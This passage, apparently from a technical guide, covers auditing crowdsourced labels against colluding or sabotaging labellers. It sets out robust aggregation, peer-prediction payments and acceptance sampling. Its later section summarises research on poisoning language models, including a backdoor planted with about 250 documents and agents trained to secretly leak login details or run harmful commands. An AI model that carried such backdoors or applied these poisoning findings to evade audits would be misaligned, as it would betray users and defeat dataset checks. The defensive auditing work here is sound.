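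Colluders who mislabel only a few items can receive lower penalties than honest labellers. In the earlier example, five people label 10,000 comments. Three are honest and 80% accurate, and two collude to mislabel only the 200 comments about a politician. The average penalty is 0.28 for each colluder and 0.48 for each honest labeller, so the buyer would remove an honest person first. Scoring the comments about the politician separately barely helps, because the colluders share the penalty for each false label. On those comments, the colluders average 0.41 and the honest labellers 0.39.

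Jagabathula and colleagues also propose a "hard" version, which gives a whole penalty of 1 to one person on each side of a dispute. It chooses these people to spread the penalties as evenly as possible, then adds up each person's penalties. Someone involved in far more disputes than everyone else still ends up with a high total, so this version is suited to catching colluders who label very many items. In the example, everybody labels everything, so all five would get totals of about 1,990.

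The hard version does come with a limit on the damage. Suppose honest labellers never make mistakes, and allocate each item to one of the honest people who labelled it, as evenly as possible. Let d₁ be the largest number of items allocated to one person, d₂ the next largest, and so on. Then k colluders can spoil at most

d₁ + d₂ + … + d₂ₖ

labels, and the best attack spoils at least d₁ + … + dₖ₋₁. If 1,000 honest labellers have ten items each, the worst that 20 colluders can do lies between 190 and 400 of the 10,000 labels. That is at most 4% of the dataset, but it could include every item on a small subject.

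No method can rely on an honest majority in the whole crowd, because colluders can target items that few honest people label. Suppose only k honest people label a set of items, and k colluders who know their answers can label the same items. Jagabathula and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any method without outside knowledge of the labellers or items gets at least half of that set wrong. If four honest speakers of a language label 2,000 comments between them, four hostile speakers could make the final labels wrong on 1,000 of them, even with 10,000 honest people working in other languages. An auditor should therefore count the labellers for each language and subject, and add trusted answers where there are only a few labellers.

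### What pairs of labellers reveal

Kleindessner and Awasthi (2018), in *Crowdsourcing with Arbitrary Adversaries*, also need an honest majority, but they look for labellers who make the same mistakes. On a yes-or-no task, let eⱼ and eₖ be two people's error rates. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability

Pr(agree) = 1 − eⱼ − eₖ + 2eⱼeₖ + 2 Cov(j, k).

The covariance, Cov(j, k), measures how far their mistakes fall on the same items. It is zero for honest labellers with independent errors and the same error rate on every item. In that case, writing s for 1 − 2e, the formula becomes

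2 Pr(agree) − 1 = sⱼ × sₖ.

With three honest labellers, we have three of these equations, enough to find all three error rates without any known answers. Suppose A agrees with B on 74% of items, A agrees with C on 74%, and B agrees with C on 68%. The left-hand sides are 0.48, 0.48 and 0.36, so s squared for A is 0.48 × 0.48 / 0.36 = 0.64. A's s is therefore 0.8, and its accuracy is 90%. The same calculation gives an accuracy of 80% for B and C.

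The buyer doesn't know which three people are honest, so the algorithm tries many groups of three and uses each to work out everyone else's error rate and covariances. It looks for a solution in which at least n/2 + 2 of the n labellers do better than guessing and have almost no covariance with anybody. With 100 labellers, 52 must be honest and the other 48 can collude perfectly. Kleindessner and Awasthi prove that at most one exact solution meets this condition. They also construct a case with exactly half the crowd honest in which two solutions fit, the same tie between two groups as before.

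The accuracy guarantee is much less useful than the tolerance for colluders. If the buyer knows every agreement rate to within b, the estimated error rates are correct to within C × b^(1/4), where C is a constant. For b^(1/4) to be 0.1, b must be 0.0001. With 100 labellers and 95% confidence, the bound then requires every pair to have about 645 million items in common. This is a worst-case calculation, and on real data Kleindessner and Awasthi used pairs with as few as three or ten items in common.

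Covariance matters because knowing everyone's exact error rate wouldn't protect the politician. The two colluders in the example are 98% accurate overall, so they would still win a vote weighted by accuracy. Kleindessner and Awasthi suggest giving no weight to anyone whose errors are correlated with another person's, which would leave the decision to the three honest labellers. They also offer a milder rule that weights each person by 1 − 2e, where e is that person's error rate, but the colluders would still win by 1.92 to 1.80. The guarantee needs a larger crowd, because in a crowd of five it would require everyone to be honest.

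Finding the correlation takes many shared comments. A colluder with 98% accuracy agrees with an 80% accurate honest labeller on 78.8% of comments, whereas a perfect labeller would agree on 80%. This 1.2-point gap is detectable with 10,000 shared comments, where the standard error is 0.4 percentage points, but with 100 the standard error is 4 points, too large to distinguish the colluder from a perfect labeller.

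When many pairs of labellers share no items, the product formula can fill the gaps. In a table of sⱼ × sₖ, every row is a multiple of every other, a property called rank-one. The algorithm in Ma and Olshevsky (2020), *Adversarial Crowdsourcing Through Robust Rank-One Matrix Completion*, starts with a guess at everyone's s. It then makes one estimate of labeller A's s from each person who shares items with A, dividing the pair's entry in the table by that person's current s. Hostile labellers can make these estimates as extreme as they like, so the algorithm discards the F highest and F lowest and averages the rest. It does this for every labeller and repeats until the values settle.

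Here F is the largest number of hostile people that any one labeller shares items with. If the agreement rates are exact, the algorithm recovers the honest labellers' values if and only if the network of shared work is "(2F + 1)-robust". Sparse networks easily fail this test, which requires that for any two separate groups of labellers, at least one group contains somebody who shares items with at least 2F + 1 people outside that group.

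Under random assignment, Ma and Olshevsky show that a crowd of n can contain a hostile share of just under

1 / (2 ln ln n).

For ten billion labellers, more than the world's population, that is about 16%. For 1,000 it is 26%, although the formula is meant for very large crowds. The algorithm still gives each labeller a single accuracy, so it doesn't protect the politician.

### Splitting the crowd into groups

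Traganitis and Giannakis (2021), in *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing*, look for groups of colluders and allow more than two labels. They build a table of how often each pair of labellers agrees. If honest labellers' errors are independent, each honest labeller's column is a combination of at most K² basic patterns, where K is the number of possible labels. Software removes stray correlations, then sorts labellers into two groups by whether their columns can be reconstructed from one another's.

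The buyer still has to decide which group is honest. It can choose the larger one, or the one that contains a labeller it already trusts. In principle, one trusted labeller is enough even if hostile labellers are the majority, as long as there are more than K² honest labellers, where K is the number of possible labels. A yes-or-no task therefore needs at least five honest labellers, and a task with five labels needs at least 26.

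The algorithm combines the suspects' answers into one vote and adds it to the honest group's labels. In the politician example, three unanimous honest labellers would then narrowly outweigh the colluders. Counting the suspects as one vote also limits the harm if the algorithm wrongly flags some honest labellers.

But the algorithm must first detect the colluders. In simulations where 30% of labellers colluded and otherwise imitated honest labellers' mistakes, it put all the labellers in one group when the colluders corrupted only a small share of the items.

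### When honest raters are a minority

In *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents*, Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016) rely on a few ratings by the buyer instead of an honest majority. In their setting, people rate items from 0 to 1, and the buyer wants to keep the best fraction β of the items, such as the best half of a set of written answers. A fraction α of the raters is reliable, and the rest may collude and know exactly how the reliable ones behave.

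Reliable raters roughly agree on which items are best, so they form one large group. If they make up a fraction α of all raters, there can be at most 1/α separate groups of that size. With α = 0.2, the buyer has to choose among at most five groups.

Two raters may have no items in common, so the algorithm works with the whole table of ratings. It estimates which items would be in each rater's top fraction β, looking for estimates that fit the ratings given while keeping the number of distinct patterns in the table small. Every rater gets the same number of top places, so a spammer can't gain influence by giving full marks to half of the items. The buyer then rates some random items, finds the raters whose estimated choices best fit those ratings, and averages their choices. Because the buyer rates last, colluders can't adapt to the buyer's ratings.

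With as many items as raters, the method needs on the order of

1 / (β α³ ε⁴) ratings from each rater and

ln(1 / αβε) / (β ε²) ratings from the buyer.

With 99% probability, the chosen items then have an average quality within ε of the best possible selection. The number of ratings needed from the buyer and from each rater does not grow with the size of the crowd. If 40% of raters are reliable, the buyer wants the best half of the items, and ε is 0.1, the formulas give about 800 ratings by the buyer and 312,500 by each rater, ignoring unspecified constant factors. A company could manage the 800. Steinhardt and colleagues show that the buyer's share is close to the minimum, but think the raters' share could probably be smaller.

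The guarantee covers average quality, which is a problem for an auditor. If a buyer keeps 100,000 items and ε is 0.01, the guarantee allows 1,000 of them to be worthless, and all 1,000 could be on the same subject.

### Tests with simulated colluders

Researchers had no known saboteurs to study, so they mostly added hostile labellers to existing datasets by computer:

| Method | Datasets | Hostile labellers | Result |
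|---|---|---|---|
| Jagabathula and colleagues | Five | None added | Majority vote rose from 80.0% to 82.5% accuracy, Dawid–Skene from 81.6% to 84.7% |
| Ma and Olshevsky | 17 | Simulated, up to about half the crowd | Lowest error on 16 datasets |
| Traganitis and Giannakis | Six | Simulated, up to 90% of the crowd | Best accuracy at most hostile shares |

The gains in the top row are optimistic. Jagabathula and colleagues tried removing up to ten people and reported the result for the number that worked best, which they could identify only because they had the true answers. Their longer paper, *Identifying Unreliable and Adversarial Workers in Crowdsourced Labeling Tasks* (2017), reports an average improvement of 9.8% across six ways of combining labels. The people removed in the 2014 tests included some who always gave the same answer and some who answered at random, so the tests are good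 evidence that the scores find careless work but weak evidence that they find sabotage.

A simulation in the 2014 paper included hostile labellers, who made up about 30% of a crowd of 100. They answered at random, always answered wrongly or always gave the same label. Of the 15 labellers with the highest penalties, between 59% and 93% were hostile. When labellers who gave very many answers were always wrong, removing labellers made Dawid–Skene's results much worse, because Dawid–Skene had been reversing those wrong answers and using them.

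With hostile labellers added, Ma and Olshevsky's algorithm did best on all but one dataset, where the ordinary labellers also seemed unreliable. But other methods did better on some datasets when no hostile labellers were added. A buyer who expects little sabotage could use another method, run this algorithm as a check, and examine the items where the results differ.

In Traganitis and Giannakis's test on a dataset of 5,000 sentences, an ordinary labeller handled about 137, while each hostile one handled about 1,500. If 20% of the labellers were hostile, they supplied roughly 73% of the labels. The algorithm's accuracy is impressive given that share, but the software had far more evidence about each colluder than it would in a real job. The colluders also corrupted 50% or 90% of the items, depending on the test, whereas a saboteur with one target might corrupt 1%.

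### How much overlap a paid job supplies

Methods that compare pairs need people to label the same items. If N items get r labels each from a crowd of M, and the buyer assigns them at random, two given people share on average

N × r(r − 1) / (M(M − 1))

items. The table compares a single crowd of 1,000 labelling a million items with the same crowd split into 20 teams of 50, each labelling 50,000:

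| Labels per item | Items two people share in one large crowd | Items two people share within a team |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 41 |
| 3 | 6 | 122 |
| 5 | 20 | 408 |
| 10 | 90 | 1,837 |

Commercial jobs are mostly near the top of the table. Amazon's default for classification was three labels, and Scale AI's work for OpenAI on GPT-2 left no time for a second person to check each label. The six datasets used by Traganitis and Giannakis averaged between 5.5 and 39 labels. Companies can also save money by reducing overlap. *Minority Reports* (2025) studies how to cancel repeat labels that are probably redundant before anyone does the work. A company that does this could exempt a random share of items so that it can still compare labellers.

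Scoring people individually takes much less data. Ibrahim and colleagues put the minimum for estimating each person's confusion matrix at around MK² labels for M people and K possible answers, or about 25,000 labels for 1,000 people and five answers. Most large jobs have that many, but enough items also need to have several labels each.

Dividing the crowd into teams is a cheap way to increase the overlap between labellers. If the buyer forms the teams at random, hostile accounts will, on average, hold a majority of the votes on the same share of items as they would without teams. But two colluders in the same team will share 122 items instead of six, which can expose people who copy each other's answers or use the same chatbot. The extra overlap helps much less against a narrow attack. If the attack targets a subject that makes up 1% of the work, only one or two of the 122 shared items would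 concern that subject.

If each item has only one label, the buyer can't compare different labellers' answers to the same item and has to rely on trusted answers or on the content of the items.

Recent theory hasn't removed these difficulties. *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators* (2026) still assumes that labellers are independent given the true label and studies what happens as the number of labels per item grows without limit.

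Guo and Kong (2025), in *Robust Aggregation with Adversarial Experts*, treat each question separately, so they don't need overlap. If at most k labellers are hostile, their rule discards the k lowest and k highest answers and averages the rest. Suppose seven out of ten labellers say "yes" and k is 2. Dropping two answers from each end leaves five "yes" and one "no", which average to an 83% probability of "yes". Guo and Kong prove that no rule has a better worst case when the penalty is the distance from the truth, even if the hostile labellers collude and know the true answer. The hostile share must be below a limit that depends on how well informed the honest labellers are.

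The extra loss grows roughly in proportion to γ / (1 − 2γ), where γ is the hostile share, and this ratio is 0.125 at 10%, 0.75 at 30% and 2 at 40%. With three yes-or-no labels and one possible saboteur, the rule leaves only the middle answer, which is the majority vote. With five labels and one possible saboteur, a three-to-two split gives 67% for the majority answer, and a buyer could send such items to an expert.

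### Paying labellers by their peers' answers

Peer prediction is meant to keep people honest by paying them according to how their answers compare with other people's, so the buyer doesn't need to know any true answers. In the simplest scheme, output agreement, the buyer pays each labeller according to the share of items on which they match a randomly chosen peer. When one answer is much more common than the other, this scheme has a flaw, because labellers can match their peers often by always giving the common answer.

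Suppose 10% of comments are abusive, and two labellers, Alice and Bob, are each 80% accurate. If both answer honestly, they agree on 68% of comments. But Bob marks 74% of comments "harmless", so Alice can match him 74% of the time by marking everything "harmless" without reading it. Even when she reads a comment and thinks it is abusive, there is only a 38% chance that Bob marked it "abusive" too.

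Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025) correct this in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* with a scheme called enforced agreement. The buyer decides in advance how many of each answer it will count, for instance 26 "abusive" and 74 "harmless" out of 100. If Alice reports too many of one kind, the software flips randomly chosen answers until the counts match, then compares the result with Bob's answers. If she marks everything "harmless", the software flips 26 answers at random and her expected score falls to about 62%, while honest work still scores about 68%.

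Most earlier schemes made honesty the best way to maximise an average score. This isn't enough if the buyer pays a bonus only above a pass mark, because a labeller might prefer a strategy with a lower average and a better chance of a very high score. Enforced agreement meets a stricter condition, called stochastic dominance. For every possible score t,

Pr(honest score ≥ t) ≥ Pr(dishonest score ≥ t).

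Anyone who prefers a higher score then does best by answering honestly, whatever the pass mark. Zhang and colleagues prove this for questions with two possible answers, provided that Bob is honest and is more likely to give an answer when Alice privately thinks it is right. In simulations with 50 labellers, 500 tasks and five labels per task, a given level of effort cost less under enforced agreement than under the other schemes.

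The proof covers people who want a higher score, but a saboteur may be willing to accept a lower one. Suppose a company uses output agreement and pays $100 times the share of matching answers. A labeller like Alice who reverses her answers on 1% of comments lowers her score from 68% to 67.64% and loses 36 cents. Colluders may lose less when the software happens to compare them with each other.

When colluding hostile accounts supply most of the labels on one subject, an honest labeller also earns more by repeating the false answer. Weighting votes by estimated reliability can create the same temptation. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) proves that weights based on expectation-maximisation, the procedure behind Dawid–Skene, don't always reward honesty. If everyone else has chosen the same reply, a labeller who may prefer the other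 one can expect a higher weight by agreeing with them.

In *Information Elicitation from Rowdy Crowds*, Schoenebeck, Yu and Zhang (2021) design payments for a crowd of self-interested and hostile people. They combine peer prediction with learning methods that tolerate some false data, so that honesty remains close to the best strategy for the self-interested labellers. Even if the payments don't deter saboteurs, they can help keep everyone else honest, which is useful because most methods for combining labels depend on an honest majority.

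## Inspecting a sample before accepting a batch

Even when each item has only one label, a buyer can pay an expert to check a sample of the finished work. If the expert picks labels at random and judges them correctly, the sample gives a sound estimate of how many labels in the batch are wrong, even if some of the errors are deliberate. However, an attacker may need only a few hundred poisoned labels, and a typical sample will probably miss all of them.

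### Estimating the error rate

Suppose a batch has N labels, of which D are wrong, and an expert inspects n of them, never the same one twice. The number of wrong labels in the sample then follows the hypergeometric distribution:

Pr(k wrong) = C(D, k) × C(N − D, n − k) / C(N, n),

where C counts combinations, as in the binomial formula for gold questions. That simpler formula gives almost the same answer if the sample is a small share of the batch. The binomial is also the right model for judging an ongoing process instead of one finished batch, according to SAS's *Types of Sampling Plans*.

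Suppose the expert inspects 500 labels out of a million and finds 10 wrong. The best estimate of the error rate is 2%, but other rates could easily have produced the same sample. The lower end of an exact 95% confidence interval is the smallest error rate that gives at least a 2.5% chance of finding 10 or more wrong labels. The upper end is the largest rate that gives at least a 2.5% chance of finding 10 or fewer. Here the interval runs from about 1.0% to 3.6%, or roughly 10,000 to 36,000 wrong labels.

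*On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation* (Klie, Haladjian and colleagues, 2024) recommends this method over the usual textbook formula, which works badly when errors are rare. If the expert finds no errors in 500 labels, the textbook interval runs from 0% to 0%, while the exact interval runs up to 0.74%, so the batch could still contain more than 7,000 wrong labels.

Small samples give imprecise estimates of the error rate. In a batch of 1,000 labels with a true error rate of 5%, inspecting 100 labels gives a margin of error of about 4 percentage points either way, and inspecting 200 reduces it only to 2.75 points. Yet researchers usually report a single figure with no margin. In the earlier survey of dataset papers by Klie and colleagues, 64 of 80 reported error rates came from inspecting part of the data.

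The relation extraction dataset shows a different problem. Its creators inspected 300 items and estimated an error rate of about 6.7%, but a later inspection of the whole dataset produced the 23.9% figure given earlier. Sampling error can't explain the gap, because the exact confidence interval for 20 errors in 300 ends at about 10%. The two inspections must have judged the labels differently, either because the first missed errors or because the second was stricter. A confidence interval doesn't account for wrong labels that an inspector accepts as correct.

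### Accepting or rejecting a batch

A buyer often only needs to decide whether to accept a batch. Acceptance sampling, which the US military first used to check equipment on delivery, is one way to decide. The expert inspects n labels, and the buyer rejects the whole batch if more than c are wrong.

To choose n and c, the buyer first sets four numbers. The acceptable error rate, pₐ, is one at which a batch should nearly always pass, and the unacceptable rate, pᵣ, is one at which it should nearly always fail. The producer's risk, α, is the largest chance the buyer will allow of rejecting a batch at the acceptable rate. The consumer's risk, β, is the largest chance of accepting one at the unacceptable rate. In symbols, with X as the number of wrong labels in the sample,

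Pr(X ≤ c | error rate pₐ) ≥ 1 − α,

Pr(X ≤ c | error rate pᵣ) ≤ β.

Software starts with c = 0 and works out which sample sizes meet each condition. The condition on bad batches sets a minimum, because a small sample can miss their errors. The condition on good batches sets a maximum, because a large enough sample will include more than c errors even from a good batch. If the minimum is above the maximum, the software raises c by one and tries again.

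Take a batch of a million labels with an acceptable rate of 2%, an unacceptable rate of 5%, a producer's risk of 5% and a consumer's risk of 10%:

| Errors allowed (c) | Minimum inspections | Maximum inspections |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 | 2 |
| 5 | 184 | 131 |
| 9 | 282 | 273 |
| 10 | 306 | 310 |

The search stops at the last row, so the expert inspects 306 labels and the buyer accepts the batch if no more than 10 are wrong. The outcome is uncertain for a batch whose error rate lies between the two rates. For example, a batch with 3% errors passes about two times in three.

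Sequential sampling saves work by letting the expert inspect one label at a time and stop as soon as the errors so far justify accepting or rejecting the batch. Klie and colleagues compared three methods on a set of 24,799 film-review items with about 2% wrong labels, treating 1% as acceptable and 3% as unacceptable. Estimating the error rate to within one percentage point took 992 inspections and a single fixed sample took 682, while sequential sampling averaged 462.

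That fits their general finding that acceptance sampling can cut inspections by up to 50%. The saving can be larger for a very bad batch. On a dataset with 6.4% errors, sequential sampling under the same standard needed an average of 92 inspections, against 803 for the interval. With looser standards, a fixed sample sometimes took more inspections than the interval. A decision to accept also doesn't give the buyer a precise error rate.

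Klie and colleagues assume that errors are independent and identically distributed, meaning that every label has the same chance of being wrong, whatever happened to the others. A saboteur's errors violate both conditions. But if the expert draws individual labels at random from a finished batch, the hypergeometric formula holds even if one person made every error, because it only requires the draw to be random. The assumption matters when the expert inspects labels in clumps, such as all those in one document. It also matters when the expert uses one batch to judge the next, because a saboteur can label ten batches honestly and poison the eleventh.

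### Looking for 250 poisoned labels in a million

Suppose a million labels contain 20,000 honest errors and 250 poisoned labels. An expert who inspects 500 at random will find about 10 honest errors and, on average, 0.125 poisoned labels. The chance of seeing even one poisoned label is

1 − (1 − 250/1,000,000)⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 12%.

The poison raises the overall error rate from 2% to 2.025%. Under the plan with 306 inspections, this lowers the batch's chance of passing from 95.4% to 95.1%.

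The expert has to inspect about 12,000 labels for a 95% chance of seeing at least one poisoned label. At a minute each, that takes 200 hours. The expert would then have about three poisoned labels among about 240 wrong ones, with nothing to show that they were deliberate.

Election auditors face a similar sampling problem. *A Gentle Introduction to Risk-Limiting Audits* (Lindeman and Stark, 2012) explains how to check a declared winner by comparing randomly chosen paper ballots with the machine's record of them. If the declared winner really lost, the audit has at least a 90% chance of leading to a full hand count, whether the error came from a fault or from fraud. If the winner leads by 500 votes in a million, switching 250 ballots could have created the lead. Auditors then need to check about 9,600 ballots, provided they find no discrepancies. Similarly, an expert needs to check about 9,200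 labels for a 90% chance of seeing at least one of 250 poisoned labels in a million.

A working voting machine should almost never record a vote for the wrong candidate, so even one such ballot is alarming. In the example, finding one would add 14,000 ballots to the required sample. But if honest labellers get 2% of labels wrong, an expert who inspects 9,600 labels will find about 190 errors. If each error counted as a warning of fraud, every audit would have to check the whole dataset.

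Nuclear inspectors also allow for their own failure to recognise a falsified item. *Multi-stratum Detection Probability Calculations for IAEA Safeguards* (Bevill, Krieger and colleagues, 2021) describes how the International Atomic Energy Agency calculates its chance of catching a country that secretly removes nuclear material. An inspector has to select a falsified item and then recognise it. If the country takes a lot of material from a few containers, inspectors are less likely to select one of them but more likely to recognise it if they do. Taking a little from many containers has the opposite effect. The agency assumes that the country will choose whichever pattern is hardest to detect, and reports its chance of detecting that one. In one example, with invented but realistic figures, inspectors make 137 measurements among 1,800 cylinders of uranium. If the country divides the theft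 cleverly between two kinds of cylinder, the inspectors have only an 11.2% chance of detecting it.

A label auditor can do the same calculation. If the expert recognises only half of the poisoned labels as wrong, perhaps because each is debatable, the chance of detection with 500 inspections falls from 12% to 6%. An honest audit report would give both the error rate and the lowest chance of detection among the attacks the buyer considers plausible.

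### Counting errors by labeller

The buyer can learn much more from the same number of inspections by recording who gave each label. Suppose 500 people supplied 2,000 labels each, and one of them made all 250 poisoned labels. Inspecting 25 labels from each person takes 12,500 inspections, about the same as before. The expert can expect to find about three poisoned labels in the saboteur's sample, compared with an average of 0.5 honest errors in a typical person's.

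A simple random sample of 12,500 labels would also include about 25 from each person, so most of the benefit comes from counting each person's errors separately. Sampling a fixed number from each person matters more in a real crowd, where a few people often do most of the labelling and a random sample may include hardly any labels from the rest.

A labeller's error count is a useful but noisy signal. If every honest labeller is wrong 2% of the time, about seven of the 499 will have three or more errors among their 25 labels by chance. The saboteur has three or more about 72% of the time. The buyer can have the expert inspect another 100 labels from everyone with three or more errors, which takes perhaps 800 more inspections. An honest labeller would average two errors in the second sample, and the saboteur about 14.

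Honest labellers differ in skill, so some of them will also have high error rates. The expert should read all of a suspect's wrong labels together. If they all concern one politician, carelessness is unlikely to be the cause. If they are scattered across hard items, the person probably needs training or easier work.

The signal disappears if the saboteur uses many accounts or has many helpers:

| Accounts sharing the 250 poisoned labels | Poisoned labels per account | Poisoned labels expected among 25 inspected | Honest errors expected among 25 inspected |
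|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 250 | 3.1 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 25 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| 50 | 5 | 0.06 | 0.5 |
| 250 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.5 |

The whole sample still contains about three poisoned labels in each case, but with 50 accounts they probably come from three different accounts that otherwise look ordinary. Counting by labeller therefore works best alongside identity checks.

Grouping the labels by subject can make poisoning easier to detect. If all 250 poisoned labels fall within a subject that has 5,000 labels, 5% of that subject's labels are poisoned, regardless of which labellers did it. An expert who inspects 100 of those labels can expect to find about five poisoned ones and two honest errors. As with gold questions, the buyer has to guess the subject in advance and define it narrowly enough. Software that automatically selects suspicious items can also narrow the search.

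### How few poisoned items matter

The figure of 250 comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), in which Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 language models from scratch. The models came in four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Larger models were given more text, as is normal, so the largest was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The researchers added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to each training set and ran each configuration three times.

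The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. It failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 in models of every size tested. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, so the backdoor's success depended on the number of poisoned documents and very little on their share of the data.

These were whole documents, averaging 1,680 tokens (the words and word fragments that a model processes), and the attacker controlled all of the text, whereas a labeller who can only choose between "abusive" and "harmless" controls far less. The backdoor was also simple, and Souly and colleagues didn't test whether it would survive the later training that turns a language model into an assistant. In a separate test, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the model's language.

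Souly and colleagues found a similar pattern in fine-tuning, where developers train an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. Fine-tuning is closer to crowdsourcing because developers often get those examples from paid contractors. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples an attack needed.

Later experiments mostly found that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data, but the number needed varied widely. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) puts the threshold at about 50 poisoned examples for datasets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples and models of 1 billion to 8 billion parameters. In *SilentCall* (2026), Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues trained an AI agent 161 times to leak a user's login details secretly under certain conditions. No run produced a working backdoor with fewer than 750 poisoned examples,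 even when 750 made up 49% of the data. Results near the threshold depended heavily on chance, with attack success rates ranging from 23% to 99.7% across four runs with the same numbers of examples.

Harder behaviours seem to need more poison. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor that made an agent run a harmful command. With 2,500 poisoned documents, the backdoor worked on 1.4% of prompts, even with 32 attempts at each. With 200 times as many documents, it worked on 20%. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the exact values are uncertain. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) reports tests of triggers made of up to ten phrases that all had to appear together. With ten phrases, 10,000 examples were usually too few.

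An attack's success can also depend on which examples are poisoned and on the model. *Pick Your Poison* (2026) reports success rates from 3% to 80% for different choices of examples, with the same model, trigger, target behaviour and number of poisoned examples. A company that tests its defences by poisoning randomly chosen examples could therefore underestimate the worst case. *ToxScreen* (2026) found that backdoors which caused wrong classifications worked almost every time in two small models, but only 2% to 15% of the time in one with 8 billion parameters.

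Adding clean data can strengthen a backdoor. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained a small image classifier on handwritten digits. They added a white patch to 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 and labelled them all "7". The training set also included correctly labelled images of other digits. When they put the patch on new images of those other digits, the classifier labelled 9.8% of them "7". When they added 9,000 correctly labelled images of 0 to 4 without the patch to the training set, the figure rose to 60.5%.

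A likely reason is that every digit from 0 to 4 in the original data had both the patch and the false label, so the classifier could learn to predict the label from the digit's shape. With the clean images included, only the patch predicted the false label. In experiments with language models, Clarke and colleagues found that an attack still needed a minimum number of poisoned examples. Training a test model on one labeller's work alone, to see whether it causes harm, can therefore falsely reassure an auditor.

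If a fixed number of poisoned labels is enough, inspection becomes less effective as datasets grow. The table gives the number of random inspections needed for a 95% chance of seeing at least one poisoned label:

| Poisoned labels | Dataset of 100,000 | Dataset of 1 million | Dataset of 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5,800 | 58,000 | 580,000 |
| 250 | 1,200 | 11,900 | 119,000 |
| 1,000 | 300 | 3,000 | 30,000 |

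If the number of poisoned labels stays fixed, the number of inspections needed to find one grows in proportion to the dataset. Estimating an error rate takes hardly any more work for ten million labels than for one million. A company that keeps inspecting 500 labels as its dataset grows can therefore report equally precise error rates while its chance of finding a poisoned label shrinks towards zero.

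These experiments don't establish how many poisoned labels an attacker needs if they can change only the labels. The label-only backdoor mentioned earlier involved poisoning 3% of the labels, or 30,000 in a million. An attack of that size would raise the error rate in the example from 2% to 5%, and the plan with 306 inspections would reject the batch nine times out of ten. Acceptance sampling is therefore a reasonable defence against crude attacks on labels, but a poor one against any attack that works with a few hundred poisoned labels.

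### Who draws the sample

All of these calculations require a random sample that nobody could predict. As with gold questions, labellers who know which items an expert will inspect can label only those honestly. A vendor that chooses the sample can also leave out work it knows is poor.

Election officials have practical ways to keep anyone from rigging a sample. Lindeman and Stark describe a 2011 audit of two contests in Merced County, California, in which the auditors first published a reading of all 7,120 ballots so that nobody could change it unnoticed. Four people then each contributed two digits to a starting number, or seed. A public formula turned the seed into a list of 198 ballots to check by hand, and all of them matched the published reading. When several people contribute to the seed, one honest contributor is enough to stop the others from rigging the sample. In Orange County,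 California, members of the public help roll ten-sided dice for the seed, and OC Vote publishes the result in *Risk Limiting Audit Random Seed* so that anyone can reproduce the sample.

A buyer and vendor could do the same at almost no cost. The vendor delivers every label with the labeller's identity attached, and the buyer stores a copy that neither side can alter unnoticed. Both sides contribute to the seed and draw the sample only after that. The list of inspected items can then be public because the labels are already fixed. Lindeman and Stark warn that an audit "might be mere theater" without convincing evidence that the records are intact.

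The buyer also needs a rule for rejected batches. If the vendor corrects only the errors the expert found, nearly all the errors in the batch remain. If the vendor resubmits a batch unchanged, a new sample gives it another chance to pass. Under the plan with 306 inspections, a batch with 5% errors passes about 10% of the time on one attempt, but about 27% of the time if the vendor can submit it three times. A rejected batch should go back for a full check, and the buyer should count repeated submissions.

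The inspector should work for the buyer or for a third party that gets paid whatever the result. Even honest reviewers at the vendor may share the misunderstandings that caused the errors, and their employer loses money when a batch fails. The buyer can have inspectors label each item before they see the existing label, so that a plausible wrong answer doesn't influence them. The buyer can also secretly add labels known to be wrong and measure how many the inspectors miss. The buyer can then use that figure to calculate the real chance of detection, instead of assuming that an expert recognises every wrong label.

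## Searching the finished dataset for bad labels

A random sample will probably miss a few hundred poisoned labels in a million, but software can narrow the search by giving every label in the finished dataset a suspicion score. The buyer then has an expert check the highest-scoring labels, or deletes them before training. The software compares each label with the content of the item, so it works even when every item has only one label.

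These scores are good at finding honest mistakes but less reliable at finding poisoned labels, mainly because most of them depend on a model trained on the corrupted labels.

### How software scores a label

Confident learning, which Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang published in 2021, is a standard method. The software sets aside part of the dataset, trains a model on the rest, and uses the model to estimate the probability of each label for the items set aside. It repeats this with other parts until every item has probabilities from a model trained without that item. It then sets the threshold for each class to the average probability the models gave that class on items carrying its label.

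Suppose the threshold for "abusive" is 0.6. A comment labelled "harmless" with a 0.7 probability of being abusive exceeds the threshold, so the software counts its label as a probable error. The software uses these counts to estimate how many labels of each kind are wrong, and it also lists the suspect labels.

Like the confusion matrix, the estimate assumes that errors depend only on an item's true class, which is false when a saboteur has one target. Setting items aside doesn't solve the problem. If colluders have mislabelled 180 of the 200 comments about a politician, every model learns mostly false labels for that politician. The software may then pass the 180 false labels and flag the 20 true ones.

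Confident learning does well at finding ordinary mistakes. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) reports that 92% to 97% of the labels it flagged in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, were wrong. On photographs of food, only 46% to 80% were, so in the worst case more than half of the flagged labels were correct. In some of these test sets, at least a fifth of the labels were wrong, which makes any flag more likely to be right than in a dataset with 3% poison.

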